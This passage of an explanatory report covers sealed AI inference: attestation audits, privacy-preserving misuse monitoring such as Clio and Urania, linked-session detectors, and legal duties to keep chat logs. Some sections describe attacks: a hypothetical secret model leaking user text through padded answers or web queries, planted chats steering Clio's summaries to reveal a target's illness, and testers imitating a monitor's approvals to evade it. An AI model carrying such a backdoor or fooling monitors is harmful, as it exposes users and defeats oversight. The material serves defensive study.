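Apple's research environment uses demonstration models and a simulated security chip, so it can't show what happens on Apple's own servers. In *PCC*, written the week Apple announced the system, Trail of Bits warned that attestation gives users limited assurance when Apple effectively owns the keys that sign it. Researchers can study the software in great detail, but they have to trust Apple's hardware to report correctly that the same software is running on the servers.

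Google also hired NCC Group for its audit. The Hacker News reported that NCC Group found three flaws in the attestation process and a timing leak in the relay that hides users' addresses, which Google considered low risk. NCC Group concluded overall that Google had firmly limited the risk of exposing user data unless Google as a whole organisation decided to expose it. By that judgement, the system protects well against a rogue employee, but customers still have to rely on Google itself.

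Among the smaller companies, Tinfoil said in its *Launch HN* that it aimed to remove the need to trust either Tinfoil or its cloud host, and it invited customers to check. The dashboard's reviewers rated Tinfoil fairly well because the settings its operators could change did not affect how prompts travelled. On the same day in May, though, the dashboard's automatic test failed to verify any of Tinfoil's models. Some of the failures were connection errors, so the result may reflect problems with the test more than problems with Tinfoil.

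Parts of the chain may also belong to a company that has no interest in opening them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a request for reproducible builds of Google Cloud's firmware was unsuccessful. A small service that rents machines from Google Cloud can publish all its own code, but its customers still can't rebuild the firmware.

### What one person found at Venice

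Venice sells access to many AI models and offers an encrypted option for some of them. Juraj Bednar, who wrote a free tool for using that option, spent a few days in the summer of 2026 checking what the encryption protected. Posting as Juraj (2026), he said he tried the AI model Qwen 3.8-Max on the work and used Claude Opus 5 to verify the results.

Bednar's tool encrypts a prompt on the user's computer with a key from an Intel attestation. A sealed gateway that Phala operates decrypts the prompt and passes it to a second sealed machine, which sends it on to a GPU. Bednar (2026), in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, confirmed the attestation of the first two machines but also found several gaps:

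- The gateway assembled its program at start-up, partly from saved files, so the measurement did not identify the exact code that ran.
- It used a development version of its operating software. Somebody could have installed an administrator's login key, and the attestation would not have shown whether anyone had.
- Its settings allowed public logs and detailed error messages, which could have contained fragments of failed requests.
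- It recorded whether the next machine had passed attestation but did not stop if the machine had failed.
- The measurements left out the model's weights and the software that served the model.

The last gap means a customer can't be sure which model answered. According to the dashboard, a customer-side check on 5 May 2026 detected that NEAR AI, another sealed service, had answered a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 with a Qwen model.

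Bednar found ways prompts could leak, but no evidence that any had. He still thinks the service gives much better evidence than an ordinary provider's promise not to log, and he seems right, because a customer of an ordinary service could not discover any of these gaps. But few of Venice's customers will spend days checking, and "private inference" suggests much more than he could confirm.

Customers who do run checks can also run the wrong ones. Venice's *TEE E2EE models* recommends checking the attestation on the customer's own computer for serious use, but describes the results of Venice's server-side checks as enough for a basic check. A customer who relies only on those results still has to trust Venice. Chutes' *Private inference*, another provider's guide, warns developers not to claim that they have verified an attestation when they have only read the data in it. In May, Phala's own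 checking tool similarly read signed statements from Intel and NVIDIA without checking the signatures, and the dashboard used the same tool.

### When the provider changes the program

An audit describes the software as it was on a certain date. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that Meta releases a new version of the base system about once a week, so Meta has long since replaced the version that Trail of Bits examined.

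A transparency log doesn't stop a provider from releasing a bad version. Phones accept any version that is in the right log and hasn't expired or been withdrawn, whether or not anybody has read it. If Meta released a version that copied every message, phones would start using it at once. The log would permanently record that version's fingerprint, and researchers could later obtain the program and find the copying. Hess and colleagues call this standard "eventual transparency". It strongly deters a company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't protect people who use the service before the copying is found.

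Meta normally releases program files to researchers with each update, but it may wait up to 90 days, and sometimes longer, if the update contains a security fix that another company has asked it to keep confidential. The base system's log entries expired after three weeks when Trail of Bits last checked. A version could therefore serve users and expire before any outside researcher saw it.

The log itself also needs checking. At the time of the audit, WhatsApp would accept entries from test logs that nobody monitored, but Meta has since fixed this. A weakness remains because Cloudflare, which runs the log, signs each entry separately. If Cloudflare and Meta worked together, they could show two researchers different histories, and the researchers would have to compare every entry to notice. Trail of Bits suggested chaining the entries with a hash function, as in a tamper-evident access log,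 so that two people whose latest fingerprints match would know they have the same history. In October 2026, Meta still described the log as a simple one without this kind of structure.

A customer can refuse changes by default. The dashboard describes software for NEAR AI's customers that accepts only versions of NEAR AI's program that somebody has already reviewed. When NEAR AI changes the program, the customer's software stops working until a reviewer approves the new version. This suits a company with its own security staff, but it would work badly for WhatsApp, because summaries would stop every week while reviewers caught up, and urgent security fixes would also have to wait.

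As a compromise, Hess and colleagues recommend that an independent firm examine any update that Meta can't publish promptly and publicly report the result. If phones also required the firm's signature, the firm could veto updates. It would also share the blame for any delay, so a provider would probably have to pay it well.

### Keeping the model secret

NCC Group concluded that fully verifiable transparency would require every file and program to be open source and covered by attestation. Leading AI companies are unlikely to publish their best models' weights to meet that standard, and they may not have to.

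If the surrounding program treats a secret model's weights only as numbers, the model can't open a network connection or write to a disk. The file format has to enforce that restriction. Trail of Bits found that Meta stored its models as pickle files, a Python format that can contain programs as well as data, so an engineer could have hidden code among the weights. Meta switched to software that doesn't load models from pickle files. Meta now keeps its models and system prompts private but publishes their fingerprints in the log.

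Even those fingerprints covered only the files' contents, not their names, so an engineer could rename files without changing the fingerprints. A file that reviewers had ignored because it seemed unused could then take the model's place. Meta did not fix this, arguing that its private files can't run code.

A secret model can also leak information through its normal answers. Hess and colleagues imagine one that adds thousands of invisible characters whenever a request contains certain words. An engineer watching the encrypted traffic could tell from the length of the answers which requests had used those words. Meta agreed that this was possible but considered it a difficult attack that would reveal little about users who couldn't be identified. Meta's sealed system also sends out unencrypted web searches, which could leak more. With five queries of 100 characters each, a model trained to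 misbehave could send out 500 characters of a user's message per prompt, although the user could see the queries.

Secret serving code is harder to accept than secret weights because the code decides where data goes. A provider can reduce how much of that code outsiders need to see by using a small trusted loader like Anthropic's, or by redacting parts of the code, as in OpenMined's Gemini trial. Either way, a company could keep its model and the methods it uses to run the model efficiently secret, as long as it published everything that controls how data leaves the machine.

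## Whether serious misuse can be caught without people reading

An outsider who has checked a sealed service's code may know that a monitor examines every chat but not whether it catches any misuse. The evidence that such monitoring works is uneven. Software can detect large, coordinated abuse without anyone reading through chats to find it. It is much worse at identifying one dangerous person, and when it does, somebody usually has to read something before anyone acts.

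### How Clio sorts conversations

Much of the later work builds on Clio, a system that Anthropic described in December 2024. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it turns a large sample of chats into a map of topics that staff can browse without opening a chat:

1. A small language model reads each chat and notes its features, such as the language, the number of turns and what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
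2. Software converts each note about what the user wanted into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups notes whose numbers are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few chats or too few separate accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of notes from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary could identify somebody.
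6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can go from writing assistance in general to help with a dark comedy.

Running all this on 100,000 chats cost an estimated $48.81, so price is no obstacle to using it widely.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages, on topics they had chosen. Clio put 94% of them in the right one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects, it put 84% in the right one of 18 categories. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to discuss such subjects, which also made the artificial chats worse. The 84% figure is still more relevant to catching misuse.

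A test on 5,000 real chats measured how much private information survived each stage. About 10% of the original chats contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That figure fell to about 1.5% after the first summary and to zero in the final group summaries. The ratings came from a language model, which had judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

Outsiders have since tried harder to break Clio's privacy protections. In 2026 Anthropic, which now calls the system Anthropic Insights, gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and a set of group summaries it was about to publish. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the team could not identify any user, but it linked one group to a popular open-source project because the summary kept some of the project's distinctive wording.

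The summaries came from a trial in which Anthropic (2026) let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude's users. Each study covered about 250,000 chats, and the researchers saw only grouped results. When such a study reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the grouped results to its safety staff.

### What Clio found

Anthropic's safety staff also run Clio with much weaker privacy protection. They switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic promises on a help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a specific person, but that promise applies only to research use. In a safety investigation, a small authorised team reads chats it has found through Clio.

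Tamkin and colleagues describe three safety uses of Clio, the most impressive of which is finding abuse that no single chat reveals. Clio detected many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual chat broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to an automated network producing spam, which Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter description of the system, dates this to late September 2024. Clio also detected a network that used one elaborate prompt to generate sexual role-play, and several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

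Anthropic also used Clio to look for problems it had not anticipated, first after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024 and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

The third use was to check Anthropic's other misuse detectors. Across groups of chats, the detectors' flags had a correlation of 0.71 with a language model's ratings of how concerning the chats were. The disagreements showed that the detectors had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, programming questions about security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They had also often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation.

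These are real successes, but they don't establish a detection rate because nobody knows how much abuse Clio missed. People are also still needed in the process. Anthropic, with good reason, took no automatic action based on Clio's groups. According to its 2026 appendix, group summaries sometimes give the worst interpretation of the chats, partly because the instructions slightly favour descriptions that name harmful behaviour clearly. A model asked what went wrong in each chat will find a fault in every one if the researcher gives it no way to answer "nothing".

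### Why stronger privacy hides the individual

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models obeying instructions to leave out private information, and an attacker can interfere with that. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a copy of Clio on their own machines. They assumed the attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted chats resembling the target's so that Clio would group them together, and the planted text then steered Clio's summary into revealing the target's illness. The attack worked for up to 65% of the artificial medical chats, and the answers it gave were almost always right. It worked on fewer targets when Clio analysed more chats.

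Anthropic considers planting chats possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because it samples chats at random and publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that people close to an outside research team could learn a study's details in advance, and that the Imperial audit did not cover this. Anthropic seems right about its published studies for now, because planting more chats doesn't let an attacker force the target's chats into a random sample. The attack still weakens the idea that several imperfect protections add up to a strong one.

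Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio built at Google on this principle. (Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.) Urania adds random noise when it calculates each group's position and size, and it skips groups that look too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled chat from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the summary receives only the most common keywords, not the chats themselves, so planted instructions can't make it repeat a chat.

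The guarantee compares two sets of chats, $x$ and $x'$, that differ by a single chat. For any result $E$ that the system $M$ might produce,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in E]+\delta.$$

The smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are, the less one chat can affect what anybody sees. In November 2026, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups without looking at any prompts or pictures, and kept $\varepsilon$ to at most 0.04 for the whole analysis.

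Such strong privacy makes the method useless for finding one dangerous person. Suppose a daily report with the same $\varepsilon$ gives a false warning of a planned attack on one day in 1,000. If somebody plans a real attack in a single chat, the chance of a warning is at most $e^{0.04}$ times as high, or about 1.04 in 1,000, ignoring $\delta$, which is normally tiny. Even if the person had 50 such chats, the limit would be $e^{50 \times 0.04}$ times the original chance, or about 7.4 in 1,000. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy. The limit applies equally to later differentially private methods such as *SHIP* (2026).

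The minimum group sizes in Clio's research version have a similar effect. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. After the Imperial audit, Anthropic said it would raise the minimums substantially for future studies. Higher minimums will protect users better but also hide somewhat larger groups of criminals from anyone who sees only the published results.

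### Linking one person's sessions

A monitor has to store some information about a person to find that person. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tests how much this stored information helps. Experts first list the components that a particular attack requires, which for phishing might include a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model identifies which components the AI's answers supplied, and Magnet adds them to a running list for that user. When that running list covers enough of an attack, Magnet raises a flag.

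A provider could in principle delete the chats and keep only the marks, a much smaller record than a month of prompts. The marks would still be sensitive, though, and nobody could use them to tell a criminal from someone who trains bank staff to recognise phishing.

An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed to detect this. The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the requests together and judges whether they belong to one attack. The monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

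Both teams compared linked monitoring with judging each session alone:

| Test | Judging each session alone | Linking sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Isak and Dressman: sessions from one user | Caught 44.6% of attacks; 96.2% of its flags were right | Caught 75.0%; about 95% of its flags were right |
| Brown and colleagues: 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Caught 75.0% of attacks; wrongly refused 2.72% of harmless conversations | Caught 81.1% to 87.2%; wrongly refused 2.35% to 3.09% |
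| Brown and colleagues: 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one | Caught 55%; wrongly refused 1.47% | Caught 65.8%; wrongly refused 1.47% |

Monitors clearly do better when they link conversations. In the harder of Brown and colleagues' two tests, a monitor that linked conversations caught 85% of attacks while refusing 4.3% of harmless conversations. A monitor that judged each conversation separately had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. The linked monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier, which matters if the last steps do the damage.

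In some ways, the tests were easier than catching real misuse. Isak and Dressman assumed an attacker who stayed on one account and didn't try to evade the detector, and Magnet recognises only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components. In the test by Brown and colleagues, however, six people spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. Some tried to mislead it with text that imitated its approvals. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 attack sessions, or 82%.

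Giving one model a user's entire history is less promising than it sounds. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) found that language models become much less accurate at checking rules about sequences of events when the related events are further apart. They got better results by having a model label individual events and using conventional logic to reason about their order. Magnet's running list divides the work in a similar way.

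All these figures come from simulated traffic. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that important gaps remained in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because companies develop and release models so quickly. A bank deciding between Private Safety Processing and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which both link requests, would need error rates from live traffic, because far fewer than one in a hundred real chats are dangerous.

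### Ten million chats a day

Rarity causes trouble even for a very good detector. Suppose a service handles 10 million chats a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 90% of the dangerous chats and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. A second check then keeps 90% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones. All these numbers are invented:

| | Dangerous chats | Harmless chats |
|---|---|---|
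| In a day's traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the detector | 90 | About 10,000 |
| After the second check | 81 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than one alert in 100 is right:

$$\frac{90}{90+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%.$$

After the second stage, the figure is $81/181$, or about 45%. The two stages together have missed 19 dangerous chats, which more careful review of the remaining alerts cannot recover.

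The example's invented false-alarm rate is optimistic compared with published research. At the 1.47% rate that Brown and colleagues measured, the detector would flag about 147,000 harmless chats a day. They used a small model from 2025, so a company with current models can probably do much better, but its rate would have to be about 15 times lower than theirs to match the example.

Linking a person's chats doesn't automatically solve the problem of false alarms, because they aren't random. A crime novelist, for example, may set off the detector every week. If false alarms were random, two from the same account would be extremely unlikely, and the provider could wait for a second one before acting.

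### Who makes the second check

If a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert, checking all 10,090 would take about 840 hours a day, or 105 people. Checking the 181 that remain at the end would take two people. It seems sensible for software to make the second check and for people to read the alerts that are left.

A provider that has promised its staff won't read chats can't have them check the ones that the second model flags. A provider that serves businesses can leave this check to the customer, whose staff may already have the right to read the chats. Otherwise the provider has to act on the second model's output alone, and more than half of the people it acts against will have done nothing wrong.

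The second model may also do worse than the example assumes, because it may make the same mistakes as the first. If one model mistakes a Dungeons & Dragons fight for a real threat, a similar model may well do the same. Reaching the 1% figure requires a second check that differs usefully from the first, such as one that uses a better model or includes more of the conversation.

The harm to the 100 innocent people depends on what the provider does next. Refusing to answer them, or asking them to explain, does little harm, so software can reasonably do either without supervision. Closing their accounts is more serious, particularly if nobody can read their appeals. Sending the police to 100 such homes every day would be intolerable, and no responsible provider would do it based only on a model's output.

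A sealed service could instead release only the alerts that pass both checks. People would then read about 100 harmless chats a day, or one in 100,000. This would intrude far less than letting staff search everything, and it seems worth accepting for threats to life. But the provider could no longer truthfully tell users that nobody else will ever see what they write.

### Threats to life in consumer chats

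A consumer chatbot has no corporate customer to receive the full alert, only the user, who may be the one making the threat or the one in danger.

A sealed service can still do a good deal to help a user at risk of self-harm. The model can respond kindly, encourage the user to contact someone they trust and give the number of a crisis line, all without anyone else reading the conversation. A false alarm only results in an unnecessary message. But if the user ignores the advice, the service can't ask anyone to check on them.

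Danger may also build up over weeks without being obvious in any one conversation. Isak and Dressman suggest adapting their method to track a user's worsening state across sessions, so that help can come earlier, but they haven't tested this. A service could do this privately by keeping the record on the user's own phone.

A threat against someone else is harder to deal with inside the chat, because the user may not want to stop. Someone outside the chat then has to decide whether to warn the police. The shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how difficult that decision can be even with the full text of the chat.

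In June 2025, OpenAI's automated review system flagged a user's descriptions of gun violence to ChatGPT. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not warn anyone. On 10 February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, two at the family home and six at the local secondary school, and was then found dead.

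In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said that it referred users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and that it had judged that this account did not meet that standard. It also said that it tries not to report people too readily, to protect their privacy and because an unannounced police visit can be distressing. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) adds that OpenAI was thinking particularly of young people and their families. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

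The software worked and people read what it found, but the decision about what to do was wrong, at least in hindsight. An alert giving only a category and a severity would hardly have been enough to settle the question, which a dozen people with more information found difficult.

The police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns, which OpenAI presumably did not know. A report from OpenAI would have let them consider the messages alongside those visits, though nobody can know whether the police would have prevented the shooting. This is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold when a person has reviewed the text, but a poor one for reporting every alert, because most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never hurt anyone.

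The shooter also evaded the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released the shooter's name, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, the company promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans, strengthen its rules on contacting the police and set up a direct contact with Canadian law enforcement. OpenAI faces several lawsuits over ChatGPT's role, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026).

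Returning banned users would be even harder to recognise on a sealed service. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or IP addresses, but Apple's Private Cloud Compute deliberately hides users' addresses and identities. Apple could stop issuing access tokens to a particular customer, but because the system is sealed, it can't learn from the chats which customer to stop.

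Meta's Incognito Chat has much the same problem. The classifiers in its sealed system probably allow the service to refuse a dangerous request or suggest help. They can check the whole current conversation, but they can't compare it with one from the week before because the server doesn't keep earlier conversations. The design hides even the amount of traffic going to the classifiers, so it seems unlikely to alert Meta's staff to a threat.

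If the shooter had sent the same messages to Incognito Chat, Meta's employees would probably have had nothing to debate and no account to ban. After the shooting, the police would have had to search the shooter's phone for the messages, which might already have disappeared.

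## What courts and regulators require providers to keep

Meta probably would not have broken any law if it had had nothing to give the police. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general rule that an AI provider must be able to read what its users send. Most record-keeping duties apply to data a company already holds, or fall on businesses that use AI to make decisions. But courts can require access to much of the data a provider has chosen to keep, as in the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI.

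### New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. It also alleged that ChatGPT reproduced articles for users, so its lawyers wanted to see users' chats. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of those chats. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI did not commit to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025), issued on 13 May, directed OpenAI to preserve all the output data it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

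OpenAI told its users that the order covered most ChatGPT subscriptions and any API customer without zero data retention (ZDR). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. Some may have, but people also delete chats for many ordinary reasons, and the order applied to those chats too.

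OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already saved, including chats that users had deleted, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue saving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites that the newspapers had named.

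The newspapers also wanted to read chats. They proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI wanted to run the searches itself and hand over only the chats related to the newspapers' articles. In its court objection, OpenAI (2025) cited the newspapers' estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of chats, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. It also argued that removing a user's name doesn't make a chat about their finances or immigration status any less private, which seems right.

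Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. The court found that chats containing no newspaper text could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, which relies on an exception in US copyright law. It also found that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and an existing confidentiality order protected users well enough, and that no authority required it to choose the least intrusive method. Stein distinguished the chats from secretly recorded phone calls because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. The newspapers also had a practical reason to want the whole sample, since they could not have checked whether OpenAI's searches were complete.

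OpenAI complied, under access controls intended to limit copying and printing, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs in March 2026. In July the newspapers asked for sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had hidden and destroyed evidence. The company called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). One possible sanction would have barred OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats it had tried not to hand over. OpenAI opposed this in August, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

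Lee (2026) points out in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that the dispute was possible only because OpenAI had preserved tens of billions of logs. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger went further, saying a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little harsh, because many people like to return to old chats, but OpenAI could store those chats without being able to read them.

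### OpenAI's encryption plan

OpenAI announced a plan to do roughly that while it was fighting the demand. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (November 2025), it promised client-side encryption for ChatGPT, in which the user's device encrypts messages with a key that OpenAI doesn't have. Automated systems would look for safety problems, and only serious ones, such as threats to life, might reach a small team of human reviewers.

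Client-side encryption protects stored chats, but the model needs readable text to answer, so OpenAI could read new messages unless it also used sealed inference. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* noted that features such as long-term memory also need access to user data. Human reviewers would need some readable text too, and a court could demand any text they received.

In October 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a much weaker protection called locked chats, which uses a four-digit PIN to hide chosen conversations from anyone who picks up the user's phone. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT now lets you lock sensitive chats behind a PIN*, OpenAI's support page stated that the feature was not end-to-end encryption and did not change OpenAI's legal obligations. Tronco (2026), in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, added that it did not change how OpenAI stored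 the chats or used them for training. Locking a chat therefore does not protect it from a subpoena.

### What a court can get from a sealed service

In an American lawsuit, a party must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control". The provider of a sealed service could produce account and payment records, error counts, and the history of its software. If the service sent web searches unencrypted, the provider might have those too. The conversation itself would have to come from the user's phone or the business customer's storage.

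A court might instead order the provider to start recording. In *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, Barczentewicz argues that nobody can force a company to disclose data it can't access, but that a legal order could force it to undermine the protection for future conversations.

American case law is mixed. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a site that helped people find pirated films and kept no logs of its visitors. A federal magistrate judge decided that visitor data passing through the server's working memory counted as stored information, and ordered the site to start saving it. Prompts also pass through a sealed machine's memory, so the same reasoning could apply to them. But TorrentSpy only had to turn on ordinary logging, whereas a provider using sealed machines would have to write a new program and record it in a public log.

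An order to write new software is more controversial. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought it, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether such orders are lawful. A judge in Brooklyn refused that year to make Apple help unlock another phone.

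Governments can also use laws written to compel access. In early 2025 Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for British customers. A sealed AI service could face a similar order, and a public log wouldn't help a provider that had to choose between obeying and leaving the country.

US rules penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, so the timing of a switch to sealed inference also matters. A company that switches before any dispute is fairly safe, but if it switches halfway through a case and relevant chats disappear, the other side will accuse it of destroying evidence.

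### Reporting child abuse material

Section 2258A of the US criminal code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, and to preserve what they report for a year. It also states that providers need not search for such material. Congress had a constitutional reason to leave searching voluntary, since courts might treat providers that were forced to search as agents of the police and throw out evidence they found without a warrant.

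OpenAI's ZDR service makes an exception for flagged images because OpenAI chooses to scan images. Once its classifier flags one, somebody has to check whether OpenAI must report it, so the company can't discard it immediately. OpenAI cites the reporting law as its reason for keeping flagged images, and the exception also applies to Private Retention. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, ZDR customers are responsible for any moderation and reporting duties that the law gives them.

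A provider that can't see images and doesn't scan them has nothing to report. If a classifier inside the sealed machine sent staff an alert reading "child abuse, severe", the alert might well count as knowledge, and the provider would then have to report an image it couldn't open. Letting reviewers see flagged images, as OpenAI does, seems the better choice for such a serious crime, although they will occasionally see an innocent photo, such as a parent's picture of a toddler's rash.

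### The EU's logs for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, and assessing creditworthiness. The logs must help people recognise when a system has become dangerous and monitor how it works in use, but they don't necessarily have to include a full transcript of every exchange.

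The provider of a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name. If a bank builds a lending system on OpenAI's model, the bank is normally the provider of that system, and OpenAI is its supplier. The lending system must produce these logs even if OpenAI holds none of them.

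These rules were due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed them in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards were late. By October the standards bodies had published just one, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

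- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include creditworthiness and recruitment.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Older systems are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that starts using a lending system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging rules for years.

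### Duties to keep less

By contrast, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts what providers can keep. Its minimisation rule limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and its storage rule requires organisations to delete or anonymise the data once they no longer need it for that purpose. A provider can defend a 30-day safety log if it can show why it needs 30 days, but it would have much more trouble defending a permanent archive kept because it might be useful one day.

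The GDPR also allows a company to keep data to meet a legal obligation, but that obligation must come from EU or national law. An American court order doesn't qualify by itself, which probably explains why the October 2025 agreement released European chats from the retention requirement. Organisations also don't have to keep data just to answer requests from the people it concerns. European privacy law is therefore quite compatible with sealed inference.

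The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs conflicts less directly with the GDPR than it seems to. For example, a recruitment system can log which version ran, when it ran and which application it scored, while the CV stays in the employer's files under a separate deletion date.

Professional secrecy restricts who may see data more than how long they may keep it. German criminal law punishes lawyers and doctors who reveal clients' secrets. It lets them use outside suppliers where necessary, but they must bind those suppliers to secrecy. A sealed service makes these duties easier to meet, but the law often still requires doctors to keep medical records for years.

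Moving logs from the provider to the customer moves most of the responsibility too:

| Duty | Who bears it | If the AI provider holds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve and produce evidence | Whoever controls the records | The court turns to the user or the business customer |
| Report child abuse material (US) | An online provider that knows about it | The AI provider may have nothing to report; its customer may have a duty of its own |
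| Keep AI Act logs | The high-risk system's provider and the organisation using it | The business that controls the logs must keep them |
| Limit personal data under the GDPR | Mainly the organisation that decides why and how to use it | The customer must justify and eventually delete its own copy |
| Protect professional secrets | The lawyer or doctor, who must also bind suppliers | Fewer outsiders can see the secrets |

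A large bank can manage this, but a five-person law firm may find that it has swapped a privacy problem for a storage problem.

### A refused loan

Suppose a nurse in Lille applies for a €12,000 car loan in March 2028. Her bank's software sends her application and six months of bank statements to an AI model under zero data retention (ZDR). The model returns a risk grade from A to E with a short explanation, and the software refuses anybody graded D or E. She gets a D and wants to know why, but the model's provider has already discarded what the bank sent and what the model returned.

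Five records would help to answer her:

- the information about her that went into the system, as it stood that day
- the bank's instructions to the model and its rule about grades
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the grade and explanation that the model returned
- a note of whether anyone at the bank reviewed or changed the result

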